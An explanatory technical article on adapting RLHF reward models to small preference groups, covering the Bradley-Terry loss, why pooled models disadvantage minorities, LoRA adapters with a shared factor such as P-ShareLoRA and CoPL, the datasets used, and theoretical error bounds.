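# Adapting reward models to small preference groups with few labels and shared adapters

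## Reward models, disagreeing annotators and low-rank adapters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a numerical score meant to predict which answers people prefer. AI developers train it on comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Once the reward model reproduces those choices reasonably well, the developers adjust a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, until its answers score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

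RLHF usually uses one reward model for everyone, which is a fair simplification for arithmetic but a poor one for tone, politics or answer length. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) drew on 95 papers and wrote that it was still unclear how to collect and use feedback without bias when preferences are highly subjective. People with rare preferences are at the greatest disadvantage because they also tend to supply few comparisons. Since 2024, several research teams have tried to help them with a compromise in which all groups share most of the reward model and only a small part is fitted separately to each group.

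### From comparisons to a trained language model

Nearly all of this work starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the probability of a choice to a difference between two scores:

P(a person prefers A to B, given prompt x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward function, and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A's chance rises to 73% if it scores 1 point higher and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score changes no prediction, and a single score, such as 3.1, can't be interpreted on its own.

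Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises this loss:

Loss = − average over all comparisons of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the answer the person picked and y⁻ the one they rejected. If the model already puts y⁺ ahead by 2, the comparison costs about 0.13. If it has y⁺ behind by 2, the cost is about 2.13, and the comparison pushes on the score difference roughly seven times as hard. Note that the average runs over comparisons. Someone who has given 5,000 of them weighs 250 times as much as someone who has given 20.

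The network is mostly a language model. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard construction, in which a pretrained language model processes the prompt and the answer, and a small "reward head" on top turns its final internal state into the score. In the paper's experiments, the head is one linear layer. The paper, like most later papers, measures quality by accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the answer marked as preferred gets the higher score.

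How the scores then shape a language model is the last of the three steps that Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, list: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. In that third step the language model, which the literature calls the policy and writes π, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts π so as to maximise

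average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the reference model π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this second term, the policy can drift into odd text that the reward model overrates. The exact solution gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, the policy therefore almost always picks the answer with the highest reward, even if its lead is modest.

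### Why a pooled model hides a minority

Suppose that for some prompt there are two candidate answers, A and B. People who pick A with probability 0.8 supply 90% of the comparisons. People who pick A with probability 0.2 supply the other 10%. A pooled model, which is one reward model trained on all comparisons without regard to who made them, cannot tell these people apart. In its data A wins with frequency

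0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the loss, −[0.74 log p + 0.26 log(1 − p)], is lowest at exactly p = 0.74. So the model ends up with A ahead by log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, and it predicts A for everyone. That prediction is right on 80% of the majority's labels and on 20% of the minority's. Overall accuracy is 74%.

A model given the group's identity would predict B for the minority and reach 80% accuracy on both groups. Pooling therefore lowers average accuracy by 6 points and minority accuracy by 60, and a developer who checks only the average will miss the larger drop.

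Even ten million comparisons in these proportions would only bring the model's estimate closer to 0.74, so the error is bias rather than noise. The same error occurs with larger minorities. If the minority's share of the comparisons is q, the pooled probability of A is 0.8 − 0.6q, which stays above one half until q reaches 50%. At a share of 45%, the model still predicts A for everyone, but with a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.74.

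The reinforcement learning step can make things worse for the minority. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, then with β = 1 the trained model would answer A 74% of the time and B, the minority's answer, 26% of the time. With β = 0.1 the odds in favor of A become about 35,000 to 1, so the model would almost never answer B.

The example is harsher than real data in one respect, because its only prompt is one on which the groups disagree. On many real prompts the groups agree, so the majority's comparisons provide extra data for the minority. Mukherjee and colleagues make this point against MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method by Chakraborty and colleagues that gives each group a separate reward model. All the sharing methods depend on such agreement.

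Telling the model who is asking does not necessarily solve the problem, although the example suggests it would. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that receive information about the user and still found lower accuracy for people with rare preferences. They attribute this to the loss being summed over all users, so that common preferences provide more frequent and more consistent training signals. That is plausible, though people with rare preferences may also supply noisier comparisons, a possibility the paper mentions too.

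### Why a separate model is not the answer

The obvious remedy is to train a separate model for each group on that group's comparisons alone. This removes the majority's influence, but a model trained on few comparisons is sensitive to noise. If the minority in the example has given a single comparison on the prompt, there is a 20% chance that it wrongly favours A. With five comparisons, the chance that most of them favour A is still about 6%.

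Actual groups are in a worse position than this, because a dataset rarely repeats a prompt many times. The model has to use the answers people did compare to predict how they would judge answers they never saw. Mukherjee and colleagues explain geometrically that when a group has few comparisons, its data limit the error only in the few directions in which the compared answers differed. If a group's members happened to compare only long answers with short ones, for example, the model may learn a good deal about their preferences on length but nothing about their preferences on politeness.

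A pooled model is biased against the small group, while a separate model for that group is too noisy to rely on. Methods that share parameters try to avoid a large amount of either bias or noise by accepting a little of both.

Cheng and colleagues tried an early version of this. They first trained a reward model on fewer than 200,000 general comparisons and then continued on a smaller specialised set. The second stage needs fewer labels because the model has already been trained on what most people like. But it can also overwrite those general preferences, and much of the paper is about how to preserve them while the model fits the special ones. Freezing the shared part of the model avoids that risk.

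### Low-rank adapters

Sharing most of a network across groups and fitting only a small part to each requires a way to change a large network with few parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the most common method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed it at Microsoft, in *LoRA*, to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning, not to handle disagreement among annotators.

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Take one of them, Θ₀, with d₁ rows and d₂ columns. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all d₁ × d₂ entries. LoRA freezes Θ₀ and trains a correction that it adds on top:

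Θ = Θ₀ + B W

B has d₁ rows and k columns, and W has k rows and d₂ columns. The adapter's rank, k, is small, often below ten. (Hu and colleagues write A for W and r for k.) W compresses an input vector of d₂ numbers into k numbers, B expands those into d₁ numbers, and the layer adds the result to the output of Θ₀. The correction can therefore move the layer's output only along the k directions given by the columns of B, and W determines how far it moves along each one for a given input.

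Training starts with random values in W and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

Low-rank adapters greatly reduce storage. GPT-3, the biggest model in the LoRA experiments, has 175 billion parameters and a width of 12,288. A square matrix of that width has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. With rank-4 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions on top of one frozen base then take up about 354 gigabytes, where full copies would need 35 terabytes. An operator can swap adapters on a running system, or add B W into Θ₀ so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Adding it in makes it hard to mix requests that need different adapters in a single batch, which is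 inconvenient for a service with many groups.

Hu and colleagues hypothesised that so few numbers can be enough because the change a model needs for a new task has low rank, even where the weights themselves do not. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two was enough. Their tasks there included writing database queries and summarising conversations. Their results do not settle whether the difference between two groups' preferences is also that simple.

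LoRA alone does not resolve the dilemma either, as two baselines in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) show. LoRA-Global trains one adapter on everyone's comparisons, which makes it a pooled model. LoRA-Local trains one adapter per person, which makes it a set of separate models. An adapter for a single matrix can have nearly 100,000 trainable numbers, far fewer than the 151 million in the full matrix but far more than the 20 comparisons a user might have given. In the method Liu and colleagues propose, all users train B together, and each group g, here a single user, has its own W_g.

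Some researchers doubt that every user can have their own adapter. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, consider it impractical to gather enough data for each user, or to store even low-rank weights for each. For a million users, GPT-3 adapters of 35 megabytes each would take up 35 terabytes. The reward models in the experiments are much smaller than GPT-3, at four to eight billion parameters, which weakens the objection about storage but not the one about data.

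### Users, groups and the worst-off

In this literature, a group is a set of people whom researchers treat as sharing one reward function. The same formulas apply to a single user, who is a group of one, but the aims differ. Liu and colleagues want an accurate model for each labeler. Mukherjee and colleagues want fairness between groups and state that they are not trying to personalise anything. They assume each annotator's group is known, and use a clustering procedure when it isn't.

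It is safest to assume a common reward function when modeling a single person. For groups like "young people" or "academics", the assumption is a convenient simplification. If a group model fits badly, it may have too little data or may be averaging over disagreement within the group, and accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which.

A low-data group, with few comparisons n_g out of the total n, also differs from a group with unusual preferences. Zhao and colleagues measure how unusual preferences are with a support rate. For each simulated user in PersonalLLM, they compute how often the other users would have ranked the two answers in that user's comparisons the same way. A newcomer with twenty labels and mainstream preferences has a high support rate, and a pooled model will work well for that person from the start.

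The group that gets the lowest reward from a given system is not always the smallest. Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the annotators, and the smallest agrees with the largest on almost everything while the middle one wants the opposite. A system trained on the pooled comparisons will serve the middle group worst, although it is three times the size of the smallest. Mukherjee and colleagues call the group with the lowest reward the "reward minority" and the smallest group the "statistical minority". MaxMin-RLHF trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. This is difficult when one group is both minorities, because the training then targets the reward function for which it has the least data.

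### The data behind the later results

Only two of the six main data sources contain disagreements between real people. The first is Reddit TL;DR, in which human labelers compared summaries. Liu and colleagues kept the five labelers with the most comparisons and used the same number from each. All five have thousands of labels, so an experiment on this selection tests whether sharing helps people who already have plenty of data. It provides little evidence about a group with fifty comparisons.

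The other is PRISM, a dataset built from the feedback of diverse, multicultural participants. Hannah Rose Kirk, the first author of the 2023 survey, built it later with a larger team. Zollo and colleagues call this kind of human evaluation a gold standard, but add that researchers can't collect more of it every time a method changes.

PersonalLLM, by Zollo and colleagues, uses simulated users instead of people. It has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from strong language models of 2024, and ten existing reward models score every answer. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten scores. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users closely resemble humans. A parameter α controls how mixed the weights are, and at α = 0.01 they found that users clustered tightly around the ten reward models. Zhao and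 colleagues set α to 0.001, so their hundred users must be close to copies of the ten models, which makes sharing between users look easier than it would be among a hundred people. Zhao and colleagues also build each comparison from a user's favourite and least favourite of the eight answers, and those pairs are easier to predict than close calls. Their minority is the 15% of users with the lowest support rate, which gives 15 users and 300 test comparisons. At an accuracy of 75%, the sampling error alone is about 2.5 points.

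DSP, the domain-specific preference dataset of Cheng and colleagues, uses no annotators. ChatGPT answered each of about 13,000 queries four times, as an expert from academia, business, entertainment, or literature and art. A fifth answer came from the existing dataset that supplied the queries. By construction, a person from a given domain prefers that domain's answer. Zhao and colleagues turned this into 500 simulated users of five types, with 60% academic, 25% business and 5% for each of the other three. The academic type has 6,000 comparisons and each small type has 500, so DSP contains proper low-data groups. The groups' preferences reflect differences in style that ChatGPT produced on request, and are probably cleaner than those of any human group.

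The IMDb and GSM8K set-ups give experimenters the most control. For IMDb, a collection of film reviews, Mukherjee and colleagues follow Chakraborty and colleagues in splitting an artificial population into a majority that prefers positive reviews and a minority that prefers concise ones. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, provides a similar test on reasoning. In both set-ups, the experimenters can shrink the minority step by step and see what happens to it. On IMDb they also know the true reward function, so they can compare a trained system with the best one possible.

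| Data | Who or what made the labels | Size or split | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR, as Liu and colleagues use it | Human labelers | 5 people, each with 5,373 training and 1,238 validation comparisons | Real; each person is a group of one |
| PRISM | Human participants | Detailed feedback, person by person | Real |
| PersonalLLM, as Zhao and colleagues use it | Weighted mixes of 10 reward models | 100 users, each with 20 training and 20 test comparisons | Simulated |
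| DSP | ChatGPT in four roles, plus a fixed rule for who prefers what | 52,000 comparisons in the original; 500 users with 20 each in the version of Zhao and colleagues | Simulated |
| IMDb | Preferences set by the experimenters | Two groups; the minority's share varies | Simulated |
| GSM8K | Preferences set by the experimenters | The minority's share varies | Simulated |

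## How groups share part of an adapter

Liu and colleagues named their method P-ShareLoRA, short for personalized LoRA with a shared component. It keeps the two-matrix adapter but gives every group the same B. Group g's version of a weight matrix is then

Θ_g = Θ₀ + B W_g

All groups' adapters move the layer's output along the same k directions, and they differ only in how far they move it along each one.

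### Training P-ShareLoRA

Training minimises the same loss as for a pooled model, except that each group's comparisons are scored by its own reward model. A training step on a comparison from group g changes only B and W_g, because the loss doesn't depend on any other group's matrix. Every group's reward model then uses the updated B. After one pass through the data, B has been updated on all n comparisons, but W_g only on the n_g comparisons from group g.

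A group that supplies 1% of the comparisons has roughly 1% of the influence on B. This problem did not arise in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because they took the same number of comparisons from each labeler.

They tried three training schedules, each three epochs long (an epoch is one pass through the data):

- The standard start uses LoRA's usual initial values and trains everything together for all three epochs.
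- Global pretraining spends two epochs on a single pooled adapter. Each labeler then receives a copy of that adapter's W, all labelers keep its B in common, and shared training runs for one more epoch with the initial learning rate cut to a third.
- The short warm-up works the same way, but with 0.3 epochs of pooled training and 2.7 epochs of shared training.

The schedule should matter most for a group with few comparisons. Under the standard start, its W_g begins as random numbers, and only the group's own comparisons can make it useful. If a group had no comparisons, B would move away from zero while W_g stayed random, leaving the group with a random correction. After pooled training, a low-data group would begin with the correction that suits people on average, and its few comparisons would only have to adjust it.

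### How many numbers a group still has to fit

Take one weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 8, and 20 groups.

| Design | Numbers fitted per group alone | Total for 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one copy per group | 16,777,216 | 335,544,320 |
| Separate adapters | 65,536 | 1,310,720 |
| Adapters with a shared B | 32,768 | 688,128 |

The last total consists of 32,768 numbers for B and 32,768 for each of the 20 matrices W_g. With N groups, separate adapters need N k (d₁ + d₂) numbers, while P-ShareLoRA needs k (d₁ + N d₂). For a square matrix, sharing B therefore saves less than half of the numbers.

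Low rank cuts the total number of parameters by a factor of 256, while sharing B cuts it by only a further factor of 1.9. Each group still has to fit 32,768 parameters from its own comparisons, half of the 65,536 in a separate adapter. With 50 comparisons, that is about 655 parameters per comparison, for just one of the network's many matrices. Similarly, in the theorems of Liu and colleagues, adding groups spreads the work of learning B, but each group must still learn its own W_g.

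The adapters in their experiment were larger than in this example. They had a rank of 32 and adapted the query and key matrices in each attention layer. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers of width 4,096, so each labeler's own part has about 8.4 million parameters, fitted to 5,373 comparisons. Sharing B therefore does not by itself leave a small group with few parameters to fit. The model may still predict well, because neural networks often do so with far more parameters than data, and a short training run keeps W_g close to where it started.

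The personal part of an adapter can be much smaller. *PLUME* (2026), which personalises language models rather than reward models, uses one adapter for all users and a per-user mixer that recombines the adapter's directions. For an adapter of rank k, the mixer needs on the order of k² numbers per layer, or about 64 at rank 8. PLUME also gives each user a rank-1 correction in every layer to restore flexibility that the mixer lacks. Unlike the mixer, this correction grows with the width of the model.

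### The experiment on five labelers

On the Reddit TL;DR summaries, Liu and colleagues compared P-ShareLoRA with the pooled adapter, the separate adapters, and a method by Park and colleagues (2024). In that method, all labelers share the same frozen first 70% of the network's layers, and each has their own version of the remaining 30%.

On Llama-3 8B, P-ShareLoRA predicted 74.65% of held-out comparisons correctly, against 73.25% for the best competing method. On GPT-J 6B, an older model, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. With 6,190 held-out comparisons, the sampling error of a single accuracy figure is about 0.6 points. All methods were tested on the same comparisons, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than this error implies, but the 0.8-point lead on GPT-J is still weak evidence that P-ShareLoRA is better.

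Each headline figure also comes from the best of three schedules, which was global pretraining on GPT-J and the short warm-up on Llama-3. Liu and colleagues credit these two schedules for the improvement over the rival methods. Both begin with pooled training, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from sharing B.

Each of these five labelers has thousands of comparisons and an equal share of the data, so none of them is short of data or in a minority. Sharing B helped them slightly. It would probably help someone with few labels more, but Liu and colleagues did not test that. Their appendix gives results for each labeler. Most but not all of them gained, and one reached the top accuracy of 78.03%. The appendix also compares two choices of which factor to share, but neither analysis tests the method with fewer comparisons.

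Such a test would not need new data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which studies a different personalisation method, started with 40 TL;DR labelers who had about 3,750 comparisons each. It kept only 100 or 150 training comparisons per person, and 50 for people the model had not seen before.

### Which factor to share

Liu and colleagues could instead have shared W and given each group its own B. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from federated learning, in which each participant, or client, keeps its own training data and a central server only combines the clients' models. Averaging the two factors separately can give the wrong correction. If one client has B = 1 and W = 1 and another has B = −1 and W = −1, both corrections equal 1, but the averaged factors are both 0, and so is their product. Several federated methods therefore average one factor and leave the other with each client.

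Guo and colleagues shared W in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model separately for each client and found that the W matrices were more alike than the B matrices. The B matrices also became less alike as the clients' data differed more. This suggested that W holds general knowledge and B holds client-specific knowledge. An experiment with 12 clients in *CF-LoRA* (2026) produced the same pattern.

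The W matrices may instead be alike because they started alike. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) trained adapters on classification and on summarisation. When both adapters started from the same random values, their trained W matrices were very similar. When the starting values differed, the W matrices had little in common even for the same task, while the B matrices were still somewhat similar. Ban and Ji also found that W changed little during training. The clients in CF-LoRA all started from the same values, so the CF-LoRA experiment can't rule out Ban and Ji's explanation.

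Ban and Ji shared B instead. They gave each of eight clients a different language task and tested every client on all the tasks. The average score for word overlap with the reference answers, out of 100, was 66.32 with a shared B and 44.30 with a shared W. Clients score higher on this test if they learn one another's tasks, which is not what a group wants from its reward model. In Ban and Ji's comparison with the full method of Guo and colleagues, sharing B scored only 1.26 points higher.

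Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they compared the two options on human preferences. Sharing B gave higher accuracy for all five labelers on both models.

Neither choice is best in general, according to Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Factor Sharing in Federated LoRA*. They proved, for a simplified one-layer model, that sharing W forces all clients to react to the same k features of the input, whereas sharing B forces them to move the output along the same k directions. Suppose the adapter has rank 1, and the ideal corrections for two groups are

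Δ₁ = u v₁ᵀ and Δ₂ = u v₂ᵀ

where v₁ detects concise answers, v₂ detects polite ones, and u is the output direction that raises the score. Setting B = u, W₁ = v₁ᵀ and W₂ = v₂ᵀ fits both groups perfectly. A shared W could detect only one feature, or one fixed blend of the two, and would fail at least one group. If the groups instead reacted to the same feature but needed different output directions, sharing W would be perfect and sharing B would fail.

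A reward model reduces everything it detects to a single score, so a common output direction seems more natural for preferences. That may be why sharing B worked better for Liu and colleagues. The argument applies less directly to the query and key matrices they adapted, because these are far from the network's final score.

Xu and colleagues also propose a way to choose between sharing W and sharing B before training. They run each client's inputs through the frozen model and check whether one set of k directions describes all clients' inputs about as well as a separate set for each client would. If it does, they share W; otherwise they share B. This rule uses only the inputs, not the labels, which limits its use for preferences. TL;DR labelers all read the same kind of summaries, so the rule would probably lead to sharing W, which did worse there.

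*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), which studies language models that adapt to individual users, provides some further support for a shared B. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each user, extracted common output directions from some of the adapters, and measured how much of the other users' corrections those directions captured. Directions from real users captured 14.3 to 21.0 percentage points more than directions from random partitions of the same size. But directions from the random partitions also captured a substantial amount, so part of what the adapters share probably reflects the task rather than the users.

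### Mixtures of adapters

Even with a shared B, the number of W matrices grows with the number of groups. A fixed set of components that groups combine in different proportions avoids this growth. HydraLoRA, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2024 for models that handle many tasks, has one W and several "heads" B₁ to B_m:

correction = (w₁ B₁ + … + w_m B_m) W

A small gating network computes the weights w₁ to w_m from the input. Ban and Ji reversed the design by using one B matrix and several W matrices, and their version scored 0.68 points higher on average with Llama-2 7B.

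Neither gate takes the user's identity as input, so two people who send the same prompt get the same weights and the same scores, however much their preferences differ. *MiCRo* (2025) describes a mixture of whole reward functions with the same limitation. Its weights depend on the prompt, so the method needs a second stage to adapt to individual users.

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, let the user determine the weights. Their reward model has one adapter that everyone uses and eight further adapters called experts, all of rank 8. The correction for user u is the common adapter plus one expert, multiplied by its weight. Training proceeds in two stages:

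1. A graph links each user to the answers they preferred or rejected. A neural network passes information along these links and produces an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes. Two users who never judged the same answer can still end up close together if other users connect them.
2. The embedding goes into a gate, which picks the user's expert in each layer. Everyone's comparisons then train the adapters and the gate.

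Users share every part of the adapter. For the earlier 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the nine adapters would have 589,824 numbers in total, whether there are 20 users or 10,000. A new user needs only an embedding, which Choi and colleagues compute as a weighted average of the embeddings of existing users who made similar choices.

The CoPL experiments used 10,000 simulated users, each with only 8 or 16 comparisons. With four types of user and 16 comparisons each, a pooled model based on Gemma 2B reached 56.15% accuracy and CoPL reached 62.57%. Separate models for the four types, trained on far more labels and with the true types known, reached 61.52%. With two types of user, the pooled model was 74.52% accurate where the types agreed and 49.86% accurate where they disagreed, which is no better than chance.

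The mixture of adapters explains little of this success. When Choi and colleagues replaced it with a single larger adapter and fed the user's embedding to the model as an extra token, accuracy with four types fell only from 62.57% to 62.28%, which is within the variation between runs. When they kept the mixture but learned the embeddings without the graph, accuracy fell to 56.75%, almost to the level of the pooled model. The gain came mainly from sharing information among similar users, and the mixture was one of several workable ways to use that information.

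These users also have little data individually but belong to large groups. Choi and colleagues divided the 10,000 users evenly among the types, so each type had about 40,000 comparisons. The experiment does not include users with rare tastes, who would have few similar users to borrow from.

### Sharing a starting point

Federated methods also divide the reward model in other ways. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) have clients train a shared base model while each keeps its entire adapter private. They use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and claim only that accuracy per client remains competitive. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), each client trains its own reward model, and the server learns only how to route between them. Raw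 scores have no fixed scale, so each client first subtracts its average score and divides by the standard deviation.

A simpler option is to share only a starting point. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, first train one adapter across all clients, and each client then fine-tunes a private copy. P-ShareLoRA also starts with global pretraining but keeps B shared afterwards.

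Kim and colleagues' main experiment has 40 simulated clients in four equal groups, which differ in whether they prefer elementary or PhD-level answers, and humorous or serious answers. Opposite preferences cancel in the average, so the common model began at 50.40% accuracy. After ten steps of fine-tuning on each client's own data, it reached 93.45%, compared with 91.45% for models first trained separately on each true group. They explain that all clients need to detect the same differences in style and disagree only about which style is better. Averaging strengthens the model's ability to detect these differences without determining which style it prefers.

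How the common model is trained matters too. A model trained on everyone's data in one place also began near 50%, but ten steps raised it only to 52.15%. Its scores for the two answers in a comparison already differed by about 16 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the federated model, so a client had much more to undo. Global pretraining may therefore make adaptation harder, although real labelers contradict each other much less than these clients do.

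Unequal groups caused a similar failure in the federated version. With 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients in the four groups, the common model favored the majority. Its accuracy was 61.80% at the start and 61.75% after ten steps, and for one of the small groups it started near 10%. Kim and colleagues then changed only the sampling, so that every training round included a client from each group, and accuracy after ten steps rose to 92.35%. This sampling relies on known groups, whereas their full method, FedGD, first has to discover them from the data. Doubling the length of ordinary federated training also raised accuracy, to 90.55%, so in this experiment the imbalance delayed adaptation but did not prevent it. However, each client had about 1,200 training comparisons, and a person with 20 may not have enough data to overcome a poor starting model.

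The gains were much smaller with real people. Kim and colleagues used data from 34 TL;DR annotators, compared with five in the P-ShareLoRA experiment, and a model with half a billion parameters. Separate adapters reached 54.59% accuracy, one pooled model with private fine-tuning 61.00%, ordinary federated training with the same fine-tuning 63.00%, and FedGD 64.41%. With 50 test comparisons per annotator, or 1,700 in all, the sampling error is about 1.2 points. FedGD's lead over ordinary federated training could therefore be chance, but its lead over separate adapters is too large for that. On the larger Gemma 2B, private fine-tuning raised accuracy from 71.29% to 71.47% for ordinary federated training and from 70.29% to 72.35% for FedGD, so most of the accuracy still came from what the annotators had in common.

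## How many labels a small group needs in theory

Two statistical analyses disagree about how many labels a small group needs. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, a group's own part of the reward model has to be learned from that group's comparisons, however many other people contribute. Mukherjee and colleagues state a bound under which every group's error falls with the total number of comparisons, n, however few come from that group. Their bound cannot be right for a group with very few labels, but part of the idea behind it still holds.

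Both results concern sample complexity, the number of comparisons that is enough to bring the error below a chosen level. Because the proofs don't specify their constants, they can show how the error changes when a group supplies twice as many labels, but not how accurate the group's reward model will be.

### The error bound for P-ShareLoRA

Theorem 4.2 of Liu and colleagues bounds a group's value gap. Take the language model trained for group g and a target, such as the best possible model for that group, and score both with the group's true reward function. The value gap is the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than

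c · √( cost of B + cost of W_g + common misfit + b_g )

where c is an unspecified constant and N is the number of groups.

| Quantity | Formula | What makes it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of B | log(M/δ) / (n ν) | Mainly everyone's comparisons |
| Cost of W_g | (k d₂ + log(N/δ)) / n_g | The group's own comparisons |
| Common misfit | (1/ν) √(Σ_tail / N) | Groups that need the same few directions |
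| The group's own misfit, b_g | Squared distance between the correction the group needs and the best one the shared directions allow | Shared directions that suit this group |

Estimating W_g adds roughly k d₂ / n_g to the error bound, where k d₂ is the number of entries in the matrix and n_g is the number of comparisons from the group. The term has this form because the proof holds B fixed, which leaves an ordinary estimation problem for W_g using only the group's data.

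In the cost of B, M measures how many distinguishable sets of reward models the design can express. Its logarithm is at most of order k(d₁ + N d₂), the number of entries in B and all the W matrices together, times a logarithmic factor. The theorem assumes that all groups have equally many comparisons, so n = N n_g, and the cost of B comes to roughly

k d₁ / (n ν) + k d₂ / (n_g ν)

Only the part with d₁ shrinks when more groups join. The part with d₂ is the cost of W_g over again, divided by ν.

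The factor ν matters most for minorities. It comes from a wide matrix that holds the corrections all the groups need, side by side. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly the groups together use each output direction, and ν = σ_k²/N is the average use of the least used direction that still fits into B. If every correction has size 1 and only m of the N groups need that direction, then ν = m/N and n ν = m n_g, the number of comparisons from those m groups. When m is 1, the group has to learn the direction only from its own labels.

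A large ν reflects both similarity and diversity among the groups. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign of similarity, but they take ν from a 2021 meta-learning paper by Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, where a large value means that the tasks are diverse enough to reveal every shared direction. The bound is best when the groups use all k directions about equally and need nothing outside them. It becomes infinite if k is larger than the number of directions the groups need, because σ_k is then zero. This looks like a weakness of the proof rather than a reason to avoid spare rank.

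Because of the square root, halving the value gap takes four times as many comparisons. (Liu and colleagues' summary of their own result has the number of labels growing as 1/ε for a gap of ε, but the theorem implies 1/ε².)

### What a hundred labels are worth

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 and a group with 100 comparisons, the main part of the cost of W_g is

8 × 4,096 / 100 ≈ 328

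If the group had to fit only eight weights, it would be 8/100 = 0.08. Neither figure predicts an error, since c is unknown and no value gap can exceed the full range of the reward. But their ratio, 4,096, is informative. A P-ShareLoRA group would need 4,096 × 100 = 409,600 comparisons to bring its figure down to 0.08.

The labelers in Liu and colleagues' experiment had far more comparisons, 5,373 each, but at a rank of 32 the same calculation still gives about 24 for each adapted matrix. Their reward models nevertheless predicted most held-out choices correctly. The theorem is about language models trained to maximise the lowest reward consistent with the data, while the experiment measured only the reward models' accuracy, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the bound is probably much too pessimistic for real networks.

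The proof suggests one reason. The step that produces k d₂ depends on the number of directions in parameter space about which the group's comparisons carry noticeable information, and Liu and colleagues replace this number with its largest possible value. A hundred comparisons can't carry information about more than a hundred directions, so this step could have given 1 instead of 328. If the summaries that people compare differ in only a few ways, the true figure may be lower still.

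Another of the theorem's assumptions excludes groups with little data. It requires that if two reward functions differ on new comparisons, they also differ by nearly as much on the comparisons in the data. The proof applies this to each group's own comparisons. If the reward is linear in W_g, 100 comparisons give 100 equations for 32,768 unknowns, so many versions of W_g score all 100 pairs identically but disagree on other pairs. The assumption is then false for that group, and the bound does not apply, whatever its size.

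The theory is clearer about what a group gains when others join. The next table shows how many unknowns each group's labels must determine, with the unknowns in the shared part divided evenly among the groups. It uses the same matrix and rank, and leaves out ν, logarithms and constants.

| Design | 1 group | 20 groups | 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning: d₁ d₂ | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
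| Separate adapters: k(d₁ + d₂) | 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| P-ShareLoRA: k d₁/N + k d₂ | 65,536 | 34,406 | 32,801 |
| Shared features, k weights per group: k d₁/N + k | 32,776 | 1,646 | 41 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the formula in the last row to Park and colleagues (2024). With 1,000 groups, it gives a figure 800 times smaller than the one for P-ShareLoRA. But Park and colleagues assume that every group's true reward is exactly a weighted combination of the shared features. Liu and colleagues don't make that assumption, so their formula includes the two misfit terms.

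### Preferences outside the shared directions

More labels reduce neither Σ_tail nor b_g. Σ_tail is the sum of the squared singular values after the k-th, so it measures the total misfit that remains when all groups share k directions. Each group's b_g is its share of this total.

Liu and colleagues also bound the value gap averaged over all groups. b_g does not appear in this bound because its average is Σ_tail/N, which the common misfit already covers. The bound is mathematically correct, but averaging can hide a group that the method fails completely.

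Suppose 100 groups each need a correction of size 1, and the shared adapter has rank 1. Ninety-nine groups need the output direction u, and the last needs a direction at right angles to u. The best shared direction is u, so the misfit b_g is 0 for the 99 groups and 1 for the last, and the adapter can supply none of the correction the last group needs. The mean misfit is only 0.01. With unlimited data, the bound is 0.32c for each of the 99 groups and 1.05c for the last. The mean bound is 0.33c, so a developer who looked only at the mean would hardly notice the last group's larger bound.

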